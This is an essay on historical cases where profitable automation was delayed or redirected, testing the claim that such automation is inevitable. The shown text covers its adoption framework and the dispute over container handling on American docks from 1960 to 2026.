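# Historical cases where profitable automation was delayed, redirected or abandoned

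## The claim that profitable automation cannot be stopped, and how a historical case can test it

A firm usually automates a task when a machine costs less than the labour it replaces, but the firm rarely decides alone. A union can strike, a regulator can withhold a licence, a court can award damages, an insurer can refuse cover, and a public health programme can decline to pay. Each of these is a lever, a way for someone other than the firm to change whether, when or how it uses a machine. Economic determinism about technology is the view that physical limits and economic incentives fix which technologies societies adopt, and that deliberate choices, including the use of levers, change at most the timing.

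Nine disputes over automation can test that view. They concern container handling on American docks, the third and second pilots in airliner cockpits, tomato harvesters and driverless tractors in California, self-service petrol in New Jersey and Oregon, computer-controlled machine tools, a sedation machine for hospitals, automated reading of medical images, driverless cars and trucks, and generative AI.

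Scholars of technology mostly reject determinism, and Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, say the field of science and technology studies has rejected it conclusively. Legislators have been more receptive. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently presented AI development as unavoidable, and that Senator Blumenthal inferred from this that attempts to pause it were unfeasible. The belief may also be partly self-fulfilling. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who expect AI to transform society come under competitive pressure to get there first.

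### The determinist argument and its concessions

Three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, bluntly state the claim that profitable automation cannot be stopped in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They argue that societies end up with roughly the same technologies, developed in roughly the same order and way.

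Much of the evidence from Barnett and colleagues concerns simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a preliminary notice, for an almost identical design. Barnett and colleagues cite the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who held that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that single discoveries are what need explaining. They find the same pattern in AI. By their estimate, the computing power to train a model of GPT-4's level became available around 2020, and GPT-4's training followed in 2022.

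They also point to similarities between societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed apart from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet both peoples irrigated and terraced their fields, built cities on rectangular grids, used the concept of zero, traded with currency and lived under monarchs with hereditary nobilities. The three founders infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society will find. They then list failed attempts to restrict technology. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but could not hold back Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, a policy that collapsed within five years.

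The last step applies the argument to labour. A person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, but a thousand autonomous robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Since the same holds for almost any job, Barnett and colleagues conclude that machines that fully replace workers will outcompete tools that assist them, and that a country that declines to adopt such machines will fall far behind.

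The essay's concessions matter more for the history of automation than its headline does. Its three writers accept that regulators have constrained nuclear power, but attribute this to close substitutes, since coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power do the same job for nearly the same price. They regard nuclear weapons, which have no such substitute, as the better test. They call human cloning an apparent counterexample, but say that it would take decades or centuries to yield a competitive advantage and that only one generation has passed since it became feasible. They also grant that "delaying or regulating" the use of a technology "may be possible", and limit the claim of futility to attempts to forgo a technology that brings quick and overwhelming advantages.

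The point about substitutes matters because a machine that automates a task nearly always has a close substitute in the person who already does it. A device that lowers the cost of one job by a tenth looks much more like nuclear power than like a nuclear weapon. By the argument's own reasoning, then, most individual labour-saving machines belong among the technologies that societies can constrain. A defender of the claim could answer that AI differs because it would lower costs in every occupation at once. But that argument is about AI in the aggregate, and each firm, hospital or port still decides about one machine at a time.

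Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replied point by point three weeks later in *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025). He notes that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts, and that the Incas used llamas to carry loads but not to pull anything. He accepts that technologies depend on earlier ones but denies that this determines which of the available ones a society pursues. His main positive example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete and which now rivals fossil fuels on cost. He also objects that the thesis narrows when challenged, from technologies in general to those with a decisive advantage. Drago argues that if a technology counts as not decisive simply because a society did without it, then no observation could count against the claim.

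That objection is sound, but the wheel is weaker evidence than it seems. Some historians think Mesoamericans had no use for carts because they lacked suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts. He may be right, but nobody can now work out how much a handcart would have saved on an Aztec road. Without that figure, we cannot tell whether Mesoamericans chose to forgo a useful machine or the machine was not worth having.

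A friendlier critic, who identifies as a technodeterminist, accepts the comparison of technology to water running downhill in *Water Above the Ocean*, but disputes the conclusion drawn from it, because some water stays frozen for a million years. The United States, Canada, Australia and India were all going to leave British rule eventually, but their routes to independence left them with very different borders, death tolls and freedoms. Someone who believes an outcome is inevitable can therefore still care a great deal about when and how a society reaches it. The critic also expects delay to do harm, with people dying in road accidents while the Teamsters, the American truck drivers' union, fight self-driving cars.

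### Three claims of different strength

Determinist writers tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The invention claim is that somebody will invent the machine. The adoption claim is that firms will use it once it is profitable. The form claim is that firms will use it in only one form and on one set of terms, so nobody can choose its design, how many people work beside it, or how the gains are divided.

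Aluminium, the jet engine and the telephone support the invention claim well, but not the other two. When two engineers reach the same design in the same year, it shows that the design was within reach, but not whether a union could have kept it out of a factory. Convergence between the Aztecs and the Spanish is only loosely relevant to adoption, since both used irrigation but only the Spanish used carts. The failed bans on machinery exports and encryption are more relevant, but in both cases a government was trying to stop knowledge from crossing a border, which is harder than controlling what an employer installs in a building that inspectors and union members can enter.

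The form claim is the weakest of the three, partly for economic reasons. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) modelled how far a firm should automate a task when extra accuracy becomes steadily more expensive. They applied the model to 420 tasks in the US economy that computer vision could in principle perform. For a single firm acting alone, only about 11% of the pay attached to those tasks was worth automating, and most of the saving came from automating part of a task and leaving the rest to a person. When one supplier spreads its development costs over a whole economy, however, the worthwhile share rises sharply and firms that adopt automate most of the task. These results give Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil some support for the long run, but they also show that the cheapest form can change with prices and scale. Where two forms cost about the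 same, a small outside influence can determine which one a firm chooses.

### Earlier surveys of restraint

Researchers concerned about AI have already searched history for technologies that people held back. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, lists delays of decades or centuries and many abandoned projects. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The Tokugawa shogunate restricted firearms in Japan for 250 years. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had undertaken or considered, and a Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. Maas later counted about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more analysis.

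Maas concludes that states held back for many reasons, including treaty commitments, public pressure and bureaucratic infighting, and not only because they judged that a technology would not work. He also concludes that people underestimate how often restraint happens, because weapons that were never built are less well remembered than those that were. He is cautious about applying these conclusions to AI. Restraint was easier when a project would bring no profit until the end of a long development process, or when a single institution controlled the work, and he sees little of either condition in AI.

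The research group AI Impacts looked for a narrower set of cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, those in which an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held off because of the harm it would do to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases. Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might be worth 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year and cost a thousandth of that, but opposition from scientists and activists has largely prevented even the research. Regulation made nuclear plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but no one ran such a trial until after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

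In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (AI Impacts, April 2023), Rick Korzekwa found that social norms constrain most when enforceable rules back them, and that regulators lean towards refusal because they are blamed for a bad approval and get little credit for a good one. He also found that blocking a technology's use slows its development. Nuclear plants at first became cheaper with each doubling of capacity. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants built, so builders learned less and costs stayed high enough to leave nuclear power uncompetitive in many places. A lasting restriction can thus make a profitable technology unprofitable.

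The main weakness of both surveys is that an abandoned technology may not have been profitable. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after 1900 partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but sales would also have fallen if buyers wanted to drive further than a battery allowed. Korzekwa's biggest reason for doubt is a related problem. The value at stake was often value to society rather than profit for the firm. Earlier vaccines would have saved many lives, but demand was not changing quickly, so it is unclear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by releasing them sooner. A firm that passes up a benefit it could never have collected has not resisted a profit incentive. Maas also describes the opposite mistake, in which later observers assume that a technology must have been unworkable because its sponsors abandoned it. Both mistakes come from judging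 profitability by the outcome, and avoiding them takes separate evidence about what the machine cost and what it saved. Few of the cases in either survey involve a machine that replaces paid labour, where such evidence is easiest to find.

### A test for adoption

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people who worry about AI treat any economic incentive as unlimited, when real incentives are finite and other considerations can outweigh them. She points out that Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial disease was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

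For a single firm, simple arithmetic makes the comparison. The firm adopts a machine if

S × a > K + C

where S is the yearly saving after running costs and expected liability, K is the capital cost, and C is the cost of conflict or compensation, such as a strike or a buy-out, in which workers accept the machine in return for money, job guarantees or early retirement. The annuity factor a converts a yearly sum into its value today. For an interest rate r and a machine that lasts n years, a = (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) contains a formal version of the same rule for AI. There a producer gives a task to AI exactly when the full cost of acceptable output, including human review and correction, does not exceed the cost of a person, and any fixed investment must also earn itself back out of discounted savings. The term C adds what other people can charge the firm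 for going ahead.

Suppose a machine costs 10 million, saves 2 million a year and lasts ten years, and the interest rate is 8%. Then a is 6.71 and the savings are worth 13.4 million today, so the firm buys the machine and comes out 3.4 million ahead. The table shows how different levers change this calculation.

| Invented example (millions) | S | S × a | K + C | Does the firm adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
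| No lever | 2.0 | 13.4 | 10 | Yes |
| Conflict costs 4 | 2.0 | 13.4 | 14 | No |
| Conflict costs 4, saving slightly larger | 2.1 | 14.1 | 14 | Yes |
| A manning rule halves the saving | 1.0 | 6.7 | 10 | No |
| Liability costs 0.6 a year | 1.4 | 9.4 | 10 | No |

A conflict that costs 4 million blocks the purchase of the machine, but only until the saving S reaches about 2.1 million, a rise of roughly 4%. A manning rule, which fixes how many people must staff a machine or task, lowers the machine's value instead of adding to its cost. If the rule halves the saving, the machine is worth 6.7 million against a price of 10 million, and the firm would refuse it even if nobody objected. For the purchase to pay off under the rule, the saving before halving would have to reach almost 3 million, or the price would have to fall by a third. Liability also lowers the machine's value. The 0.6 million in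 the last row is what a firm should set aside each year for a one-in-a-hundred chance of a 60 million judgment.

### Why some levers wear off

How long a lever lasts depends largely on whether it imposes a lump sum or a yearly loss. If wages, and with them S, grow by 3% a year, and the firm repeats its calculation each year using that year's saving, the 4 million conflict delays the machine by less than two years and the manning rule by more than thirteen. A firm that expected wages to rise would move earlier in both cases, but the gap between the two would remain. Strikes and severance payments are lump sums, so they delay automation only until rising wages or cheaper machines outweigh them. A rule that takes away a share of the saving costs the firm more as the saving grows, so it keeps its force for as long as it is in place.

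Whether the rule survives depends partly on who holds it. In the example, the firm would gain 3.4 million if workers gave up the manning rule, so it would pay them up to that amount, and workers who value the rule at less than that have reason to sell. A lever that its holder can sell therefore tends to end in a bargain. Regulators and courts cannot lawfully take such a payment, so a firm that wants to remove their levers has to persuade a legislature, win a case, produce better safety evidence or redesign the machine.

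The other way levers fail is through leakage, the movement of work to firms, places or products that a lever does not reach. If the manning rule binds one firm but not its neighbour, the neighbour installs the machine and, after covering the capital cost, has about half a million a year it can use to undercut the first firm's prices. The rule remains in force, but the work it covers shrinks. A bottleneck is a point that work cannot easily avoid, which gives whoever controls it bargaining power. A lever applied there causes little leakage because customers cannot easily go elsewhere.

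Heninger argues in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that regulation drives less innovation abroad than people fear. He says that innovation clusters in a few cities, that these clusters are hard to rebuild elsewhere, and that a country which crushes one by regulation usually ends progress in that industry instead of exporting it. By his account, most of the evidence is for pauses of about fifty years. He also says that stopping innovation is much easier than stopping the spread of something that already exists, and a union or regulator that confronts a working machine has the harder task. For AI, he notes that software crosses borders easily, but that only one or a few companies in the world can do the leading work at several stages of the supply chain, which makes those stages possible bottlenecks.

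### Three outcomes and four questions

A lever that works can delay a technology, redirect it or lead to its abandonment. A delayed technology arrives in the same form, but later. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed half a million people a year worldwide. A redirected technology arrives in a different form or on different terms, for instance with a buy-out attached or with a person still in charge of it. An abandoned technology is one that its makers or users give up.

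Determinists accept that automation can be delayed, so the length of a delay matters. Thirty years is short in the history of technology but covers most of a working life. Abandonment is harder to establish, because anyone can call it a delay that has not ended yet, a move Drago complains about. Setting a date avoids this problem. If a machine was profitable in a given year and firms still did not use it decades later, the adoption claim failed for that period, whatever happens afterwards. A lasting redirection counts against the form claim even when the adoption claim holds.

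The same four questions therefore apply to each of the nine disputes, starting with whether the machine was profitable. The best evidence is what firms spent on it and saved by it when the lever first took effect, because a long restriction can raise costs and make the original decision look financially sound, as Korzekwa's nuclear example shows. Manufacturers' forecasts are weaker evidence, since manufacturers had machines to sell.

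An account of each case must identify which person or body had the power to say no and which term in the inequality that power changed. Naming the body is not enough, because a strike threat and a manning rule may come from the same union but last for very different lengths of time.

An account of how long the lever held needs a start date, an end date and the reason it ended, whether that was a buy-out, a change in the law, leakage, or a machine so much cheaper that the lever no longer mattered.

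A useful comparison is a place or firm where the same machine was available but the lever was absent. If firms there adopted it quickly and kept it, the machine was probably profitable, and the lever probably explains the different outcome in the original case. If they ignored it too, the lever may have blocked a machine that nobody wanted. These comparisons are always imperfect, because wages, scale and law differ from place to place, and a country may lack a lever because its workers had less to lose. They are still better evidence than the machine's absence alone, which much of the earlier survey work had to rely on.

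The nine disputes were chosen because somebody resisted, so they cannot show how often resistance succeeds. They leave out every machine that firms installed without a fight, surely the great majority. The determinist claim is universal, however, so a single clearly profitable machine that resistance kept out or reshaped for decades is enough to refute it in that form.

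## Container handling on American docks since 1960

In the early 1950s most sea freight was handled piece by piece. Gangs of longshoremen, who load and unload ships, stacked barrels, bales and crates into sling loads on the pier and stowed them by hand in the hold. The shipping container, which came into use in 1956, moved most of that work off the dock. A shipper packs a steel box at a factory or warehouse, a truck brings it to the pier, and a crane lifts it aboard in one movement.

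Levinson (2012), in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*, writes that union leaders on both coasts foresaw dire consequences for their members. Both unions could stop work at the ports, a bottleneck for overseas trade. The Pacific union gave up its work rules in exchange for money, while the Atlantic union kept as much of the old work as it could and imposed charges on the rest.

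### A buy-out on the Pacific coast

On 18 October 1960 the Pacific dockworkers' union, now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), reached a deal with the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), which bargains for the employers. The *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change working methods, bring in labour-saving devices and stop hiring men they did not need.

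The union gave up several rules to make this possible. The limit on the weight of a sling load now applied only where the method and the number of men were the same as when the union had negotiated it, so an employer who brought in a machine could order heavier loads. The rule on the "first place of rest", the spot on the dock where cargo was set down before longshoremen took it to the ship, could no longer be read as requiring them to handle the same goods more than once. A pallet that arrived ready-built could go straight to the ship's tackle.

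The minimum gang for loose cargo also changed, to a winch driver, a hatch tender, two sling men and four men in the hold, plus a gang boss in ports that used one. Employers had to add two men for unloading by hand and four for loading by hand. The memorandum withheld approval of "four-on four-off", a custom in which half the men rested while the other half worked.

The most important clause for containers covered methods nobody had used before. The employer had to discuss manning with the union, but if they could not agree, the employer could use its own figure, and work continued while the dispute went through the grievance procedure.

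In return the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. Part of it guaranteed a minimum number of hours' pay each week, but only if hours fell because of the new methods rather than slack trade. The rest paid for benefits, including early retirement, which the two sides could jointly make compulsory. The guarantee covered longshoremen and clerks who were already fully registered in 1960, but not casual workers or anyone who joined the industry later. The employers' risk was also limited, because the guarantees would shrink if the money ran short, and the union would forfeit up to $13,650 for each day of an illegal stoppage.

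Under the adoption test, the fund was a one-off cost of conflict, which the employers weighed against a saving that would continue after the payments stopped. The memorandum contains no estimate of that saving. The employers' purchase of a second agreement in 1966, for another five years, suggests that it was well above $29 million. The second agreement dropped the wage guarantee, which had gone unused because trade was growing.

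When that agreement expired on 1 July 1971, the ILWU struck the whole coast for a total of 134 days, interrupted by a federal injunction. The buy-out had let employers use machines freely on the dock, but it had not settled where the work would be done. Once shippers packed goods into containers, as Levinson explains, warehouses and repair shops could move miles inland, and workers using computers could plan the loading and check the cargo. The union found that other people were doing its members' jobs. Its demands in 1971 included the work of packing containers near the ports and a new weekly pay guarantee, and it won the guarantee. The dispute over who does the work has continued since. In 2012 thousands of dockworkers refused to cross the picket lines of a few hundred striking clerks in southern California, which disrupted about $1 billion of trade a day.

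### Royalties and a 50-mile rule on the Atlantic coast

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. On 16 November 1960, four weeks after the Pacific deal, a New York arbitration board set the union's first payment for containers, a royalty on those that other workers had packed or unpacked away from the pier. The rate rose with mechanisation, from 35 cents a ton on an ordinary ship to 70 cents on a partly converted one and a dollar on a ship with more than 40% of its space fitted for containers. The award, which the current ILA contract reprints, also allowed the union to ask for more if containers did substantially greater harm to employment.

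Two more royalties followed, in 1971 and 1977, and employers still pay all three. The ILA's *Master Contract* with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), the employers' group on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, sets each at $1 a ton on full container ships. Three other levies had brought the total to $5.10 a ton by the 2012 contract, so a carrier paid $51 on a box holding ten tons of cargo. From 2015 the two sides cut the charge on Caribbean trade through southern ports to 55 cents a ton, because carriers that used ILA labour were losing business under the full levy. A per-ton levy lasts much longer than a lump sum, but it also gives shippers a reason to use carriers that don't pay it.

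The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) tried to keep container work from moving off the piers with its Rules on Containers. If a container held goods from more than one owner and would otherwise have been packed or emptied within 50 miles of the port, longshoremen had to pack or empty it at the pier. A manufacturer that filled a container with its own goods could send it through unopened. Carriers owed the royalty fund $1,000 for each container that broke the rules, and the ILA could stop handling the containers of a carrier that did not pay. The rules also barred carriers from moving containers in batches to storage elsewhere in order to take work from the union.

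Trucking and warehousing firms that packed mixed loads near the ports saw the rules as an attempt to take their business. Federal labour law forbids a union to make an employer boycott other firms, but lets it defend work that its members have traditionally done. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces that law, found the rules illegal. In 1980 the Supreme Court ordered the Board to reconsider, because it had looked only at where the packing now took place and had ignored how containers had changed the longshoremen's own work. The Board again found part of the rules illegal, but in 1985 the Court upheld the rules as a lawful defence of existing work.

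The union's victory lasted two years. In 1987 the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates shipping lines, decided that carriers unlawfully discriminated against some shippers by applying the 50-mile rules, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1988. The Commission was protecting the carriers' customers and had no duty to weigh dockworkers' jobs. The current contract still reprints much of the rules' text, including the $1,000 payment.

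The ILA also won a guaranteed annual income for members who lost hours because of containers. In New York, the guarantee began in the 1960s at 1,600 hours' pay a year and later rose to 2,080, a full working year. Levinson reports that in 2005 some New York longshoremen displaced by containers decades earlier were still receiving payments funded by a tax on containers.

Neither union kept the container out. Five of the ten largest American container ports are now on the Pacific coast and five on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. Levinson credits the 1960 agreement with making Los Angeles and Long Beach the largest of all, although the growth of trade with Asia would have favoured those ports anyway. Both coasts lost most of their cargo-handling jobs per ton shipped. Pacific employers paid a fixed sum for the freedom to mechanise and then had to bargain over work that had moved, while Atlantic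 employers are still paying royalties 66 years later. Handling containers was so much cheaper than handling loose cargo that employers could afford either arrangement.

### What the machines on a robotic terminal do

The machines now in dispute handle the containers. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, describes how they work together. A central program, the terminal operating system, tracks every container and sends each machine its next job. At the gate, radio tags and cameras with text-recognition software identify the truck and its container. Driverless vehicles carry containers between the ship and the yard, where gantry cranes on rails or tyres stack them. With some of these cranes, a worker in an office uses cameras to guide the container through the last few inches onto a truck. An operator can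 also run a ship crane from a remote console instead of a cab high above the deck.

GAO counted how many of the ten largest American container ports and how many of ten large foreign ones had each type of machine in at least one terminal by June 2023.

| Machine | Task it removes or moves | US ports | Foreign ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated gate | Clerk who writes down truck and container details | 10 | 10 |
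| Automated gantry crane | Driver in the cab of a yard crane | 4 | 9 |
| Automated guided vehicle | Driver who hauls boxes between quay and yard | 1 | 7 |
| Automated straddle carrier | Driver who carries and stacks boxes in the yard | 1 | 0 |
| Remotely operated ship crane | Moves the driver from the cab to an office | 0 | 6 |

Every American port in the review had automated gates, even though the same unions work there. The gates use existing infrastructure and need little capital, and most of the people GAO interviewed thought they had improved performance. Automated gates have also eliminated jobs. Angell (2026) quotes Kesa Sten, president of the ILWU clerks' local in Seattle and Tacoma, who remembers a clerk in every gate booth and says one person can now do the work of five. She also complains that the cameras let damaged containers through. Some terminals have kept their clerks and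 had them check what the cameras read.

The yard and quay machines are a different case. They cost far more, and it is here that the American and foreign ports diverge.

### The 2024 strike and the contract to 2030

The ILA entered its 2024 negotiations opposed even to semi-automation, in which machines do part of the job and a person does the rest. S&P Global reported that the union's president, Harold Daggett, had told about 1,600 members at a convention to prepare for battle. According to Fortune (2025), port operators replied that American ports were falling behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. The union struck from 1 to 3 October 2024. FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* reports that the strike halted container traffic at 14 ports from Massachusetts to Texas. The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for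 Technology* reports that Donald Trump, then president-elect, met the union's leaders in December and came out strongly against port automation.

Members ratified a six-year contract on 25 February 2025, according to Progressive Railroading's *Longshoremen ratify 6-year contract with USMX* (2025). It raises top basic pay from $39 to $63 an hour and runs to 30 September 2030. Daggett said it would cost employers $35 billion, compared with $18 billion for the previous contract. He also claimed that it gave full protection against automation, but its terms provide less than that.

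The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment for its duration, but defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". The ban therefore doesn't cover a crane that needs a person to guide a container through the last few inches, and it may not cover one that needs a person only to approve each move. The contract also bans remotely operated ship cranes. No large American port had any in 2023, so employers gave up the option to install them but lost no existing equipment.

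The main compromise concerned yard cranes. Employers may install new ones and run them remotely, but an ILA operator must control the vertical and horizontal movement of boxes going to and from ships and trucks. Employers must assign at least one operator per crane when the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, and local negotiators set the number when it is serving only ships. Cranes already in use keep their existing staffing.

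Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes a promise of one added job for every semi-automated crane, including at sites that already have them, and says that the new jobs in New Jersey will be in maintenance. The Master Contract's wording is narrower, so the rest of the promise is presumably in local agreements. Labor Notes also concedes that a semi-automated yard still uses less labour than a conventional one, and expects such yards to spread. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 of these cranes to its 116.

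If one person could otherwise supervise four cranes, Virginia's 36 new cranes would need nine operators on a shift instead of 36 under the manning rule. At the 2029 rate of $63 an hour, the 27 extra operators would cost roughly $3.4 million a year in basic pay for each 2,000-hour shift if the rule applied all the time, and the cost would rise with wages. The ratio of four is an assumption, and the true figure is probably lower because the rule does not apply when the terminal is serving only ships or only trucks.

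The employer must follow a fixed procedure before buying any other new technology. It writes to the union, describing the machine and the manning it proposes. Local negotiators have 120 days to agree. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If it remains unsettled, the dispute must go to an arbitrator within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing. The whole sequence can take about seven months, plus the hearing. An operator that breaks these provisions owes $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to admit the violation, its workers may stop work.

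The union cannot block a semi-automated machine forever, because the arbitrator's decision binds both sides. Under the Pacific agreement of 1960, the employer's manning took effect at once and the union had to challenge it. Under the Atlantic contract, the old method continues until the two sides agree or the arbitrator rules, so delay now hurts the employer.

The contract also protects clerical work by reserving for ILA members the computer work involved in timekeeping and in locating containers in the yard. Because it defines this work by task rather than by type of software, on a plain reading it would also cover an AI system that kept time sheets or tracked containers. The contract does not set how many clerks must do the work, however, so the union's claim to it can protect few jobs, as at the automated gates, where one clerk can cover five lanes.

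### Whether the machines pay

GAO found that nobody could show that port automation saves money, though much of the argument about it assumes that it does. Its staff interviewed 34 port authorities, terminal operators, equipment vendors, unions and others, and visited terminals in the United States, Belgium and the Netherlands. They found too few studies published since 2018 to support broad conclusions. They also asked for data on the effects of automation, but none were available. GAO's findings on performance are therefore the opinions of interested parties, who disagreed.

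Most of them said that automation could increase a terminal's capacity, mainly because automated cranes can stack boxes closer together. A few said that the equipment moved boxes more slowly than human drivers, stopped when rain or fog obscured its sensors, and needed a person whenever something unexpected happened. Two terminal operators, one American and one foreign, said that their automated equipment was still slower after several years of use, contrary to their expectations. Operators have reason to defend an expensive purchase, so these admissions deserve more weight than favourable reports. Another company tried remote cranes in its yard, found that they were slower and that the crane drivers liked them less, and went back to conventional ones without being forced to by a strike or contract clause.

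The International Transport Forum, an OECD-affiliated body, also concluded in 2021 that automated ports around the world are generally no more productive than conventional ones. A slower terminal can still be profitable, however, if it needs far fewer workers or if land is scarce.

A few American ports and operators told GAO that automated cargo equipment takes 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it is near the end of its working life. At the 8% interest rate used earlier in the adoption test, and assuming a machine lasts 20 years, each dollar it saves per year is worth $9.82 today. A machine with a 10-year payback saves a tenth of its price each year, so its savings are worth 98% of its price. With a 15-year payback, they are worth 65%. On these figures, a firm that needs an 8% return would at best come close to breaking even.

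The figures, however, come from ports where unions already limit the savings, and a few of GAO's interviewees said that rules requiring a minimum number of union workers reduce the benefit. The estimates therefore don't show how profitable the machines would be without those rules. Because a small yearly loss is enough to change the decision, such a rule has more influence here than it had on the adoption of containers.

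Whether automating a terminal is worthwhile depends heavily on volume, and also on land. One interviewee put the minimum for a worthwhile investment at 2.5 to 3 million twenty-foot containers a year, more than most American container ports handle. One operator automated a new site because its narrow shape required dense stacking, and said it might not have done so on its existing terminals. The extra traffic at the new site created hundreds of jobs, although each piece of equipment needed fewer workers. Another operator spent ten years rebuilding its old terminals into a single automated one. Its officials told GAO that capacity had doubled and that the terminal was the most productive in the country, although the machines broke down more often and total labour costs rose.

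Employers and the dockworkers' union, the ILWU, have each paid for research on automation and jobs on the Pacific coast. The employers cite a study, summarised in Tirschwell's *Running interference* (2026), which reported that automated terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach handled 44% more cargo than the others during the covid pandemic, and that longshore employment there grew faster. The ILWU commissioned the Economic Roundtable, a research group in Los Angeles, which reported in 2022 that automation had eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year at two terminals in 2020 and 2021.

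Both findings can be true, because a terminal that needs fewer hours per box can still employ more people if it attracts enough extra boxes. Some of those boxes would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring terminal that used more labour. The employers' comparison also does not separate the effect of the robots from the effect of rebuilding the terminal around them. The UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and Dockwork Report* (2023), which state law required, had both the union and the employers on its advisory panel. It found that dockworkers widely feared for the quality of their jobs and their careers, and that operators planned to continue automating anyway.

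Some terminals in Rotterdam have used automated equipment since the early 1990s, about two decades before most of their American counterparts. Singapore and most of the other foreign ports that GAO examined also have automated yard cranes. But the foreign ports handle more cargo than American ports, and they move more of it from one ship to another, which is simpler to automate than loading trucks. Officials in Singapore called that a key consideration in their decision to automate. One foreign interviewee said that some European countries regard automation as a necessity because they are short of workers. These differences would have slowed American automation even without a union, so earlier automation abroad is not strong evidence that the machines were profitable for American ports all along.

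Employers on the US Pacific coast have had a contractual right to automate since 2008, yet in 2023 none of the five large Pacific ports in the review had a remotely operated ship crane. Either the cranes were not worth buying there, or the right was weaker in practice than it appeared.

### Permits and picket lines in California

By 2026 the contractual right to automate was less useful than it had appeared, at least in southern California. Terminal operators there lease their land from public ports and need the port commission's approval for major construction. Tirschwell reports that it has become difficult, if not impossible, to get approval for automation that the ILWU opposes, even if the contract allows it. The change began in 2019, when the operator of Pier 400 in Los Angeles applied for a construction permit and protests disrupted the commission's meetings.

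Two projects have since stalled. At the largest terminal in Long Beach, a manning agreement with the union dates from about 2023, but its concessions would raise labour costs enough to undermine the financial case for automating. The commission has approved nothing, and nobody has announced any automation. At the Fenix terminal in Los Angeles, the operator let a rail project go ahead in the hope that the port would support an automated berth, but it has still not filed an application. Port officials prefer the example of Long Beach Container Terminal, which won the union's approval before it automated and finished the work in 2021. According to the Journal of Commerce (2026), the terminal is now widely regarded as the most efficient in the harbour.

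The union has also turned to the state legislature, but in October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped automated and remotely operated port equipment from drawing power from the state grid. Employers argue that such campaigns may breach the ILWU's promise not to interfere with labour-saving devices, while others answer that lobbying by members is free speech. In effect the union has regained, through public bodies, the power to resist automation that it had sold by contract. Employers will find this power harder to buy back, because a port commission answers to city politics and cannot accept a buy-out. It is also less secure for the union, because it depends on officials who could change their minds or lose office.

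The present West Coast contract expires on 1 July 2028, two weeks before the Olympic Games open in Los Angeles. The 2022–23 talks left the existing rules on automation largely in place. SupplyChainBrain's *The Issues Already Shaping 2028's West Coast Port Labor Talks* reports that the ILWU's president, Bobby Olvera Jr., warned employers in May 2026 not to rely on trust earned in previous contracts. Some people in the industry expect the union to seek new limits on automation, but one told the Journal of Commerce that the union doesn't need them because its present methods already work. Mongelluzzo (2026) describes port authorities that now look for projects both the operator and the union will support.

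A smaller dispute in November 2026 showed how much pressure the union can still apply. The ILWU's Local 26 represents about 250 watchmen who control the terminal gates at Los Angeles and Long Beach, roughly 2% of the workforce. Their contract had expired in July 2025, and *Negotiations continue as workers are poised to strike* (Buer, 2026) reported that other dockworkers were ready to honour their picket line. The employers said a strike would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the two ports' cargo, according to *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (MarineLink, 2026).

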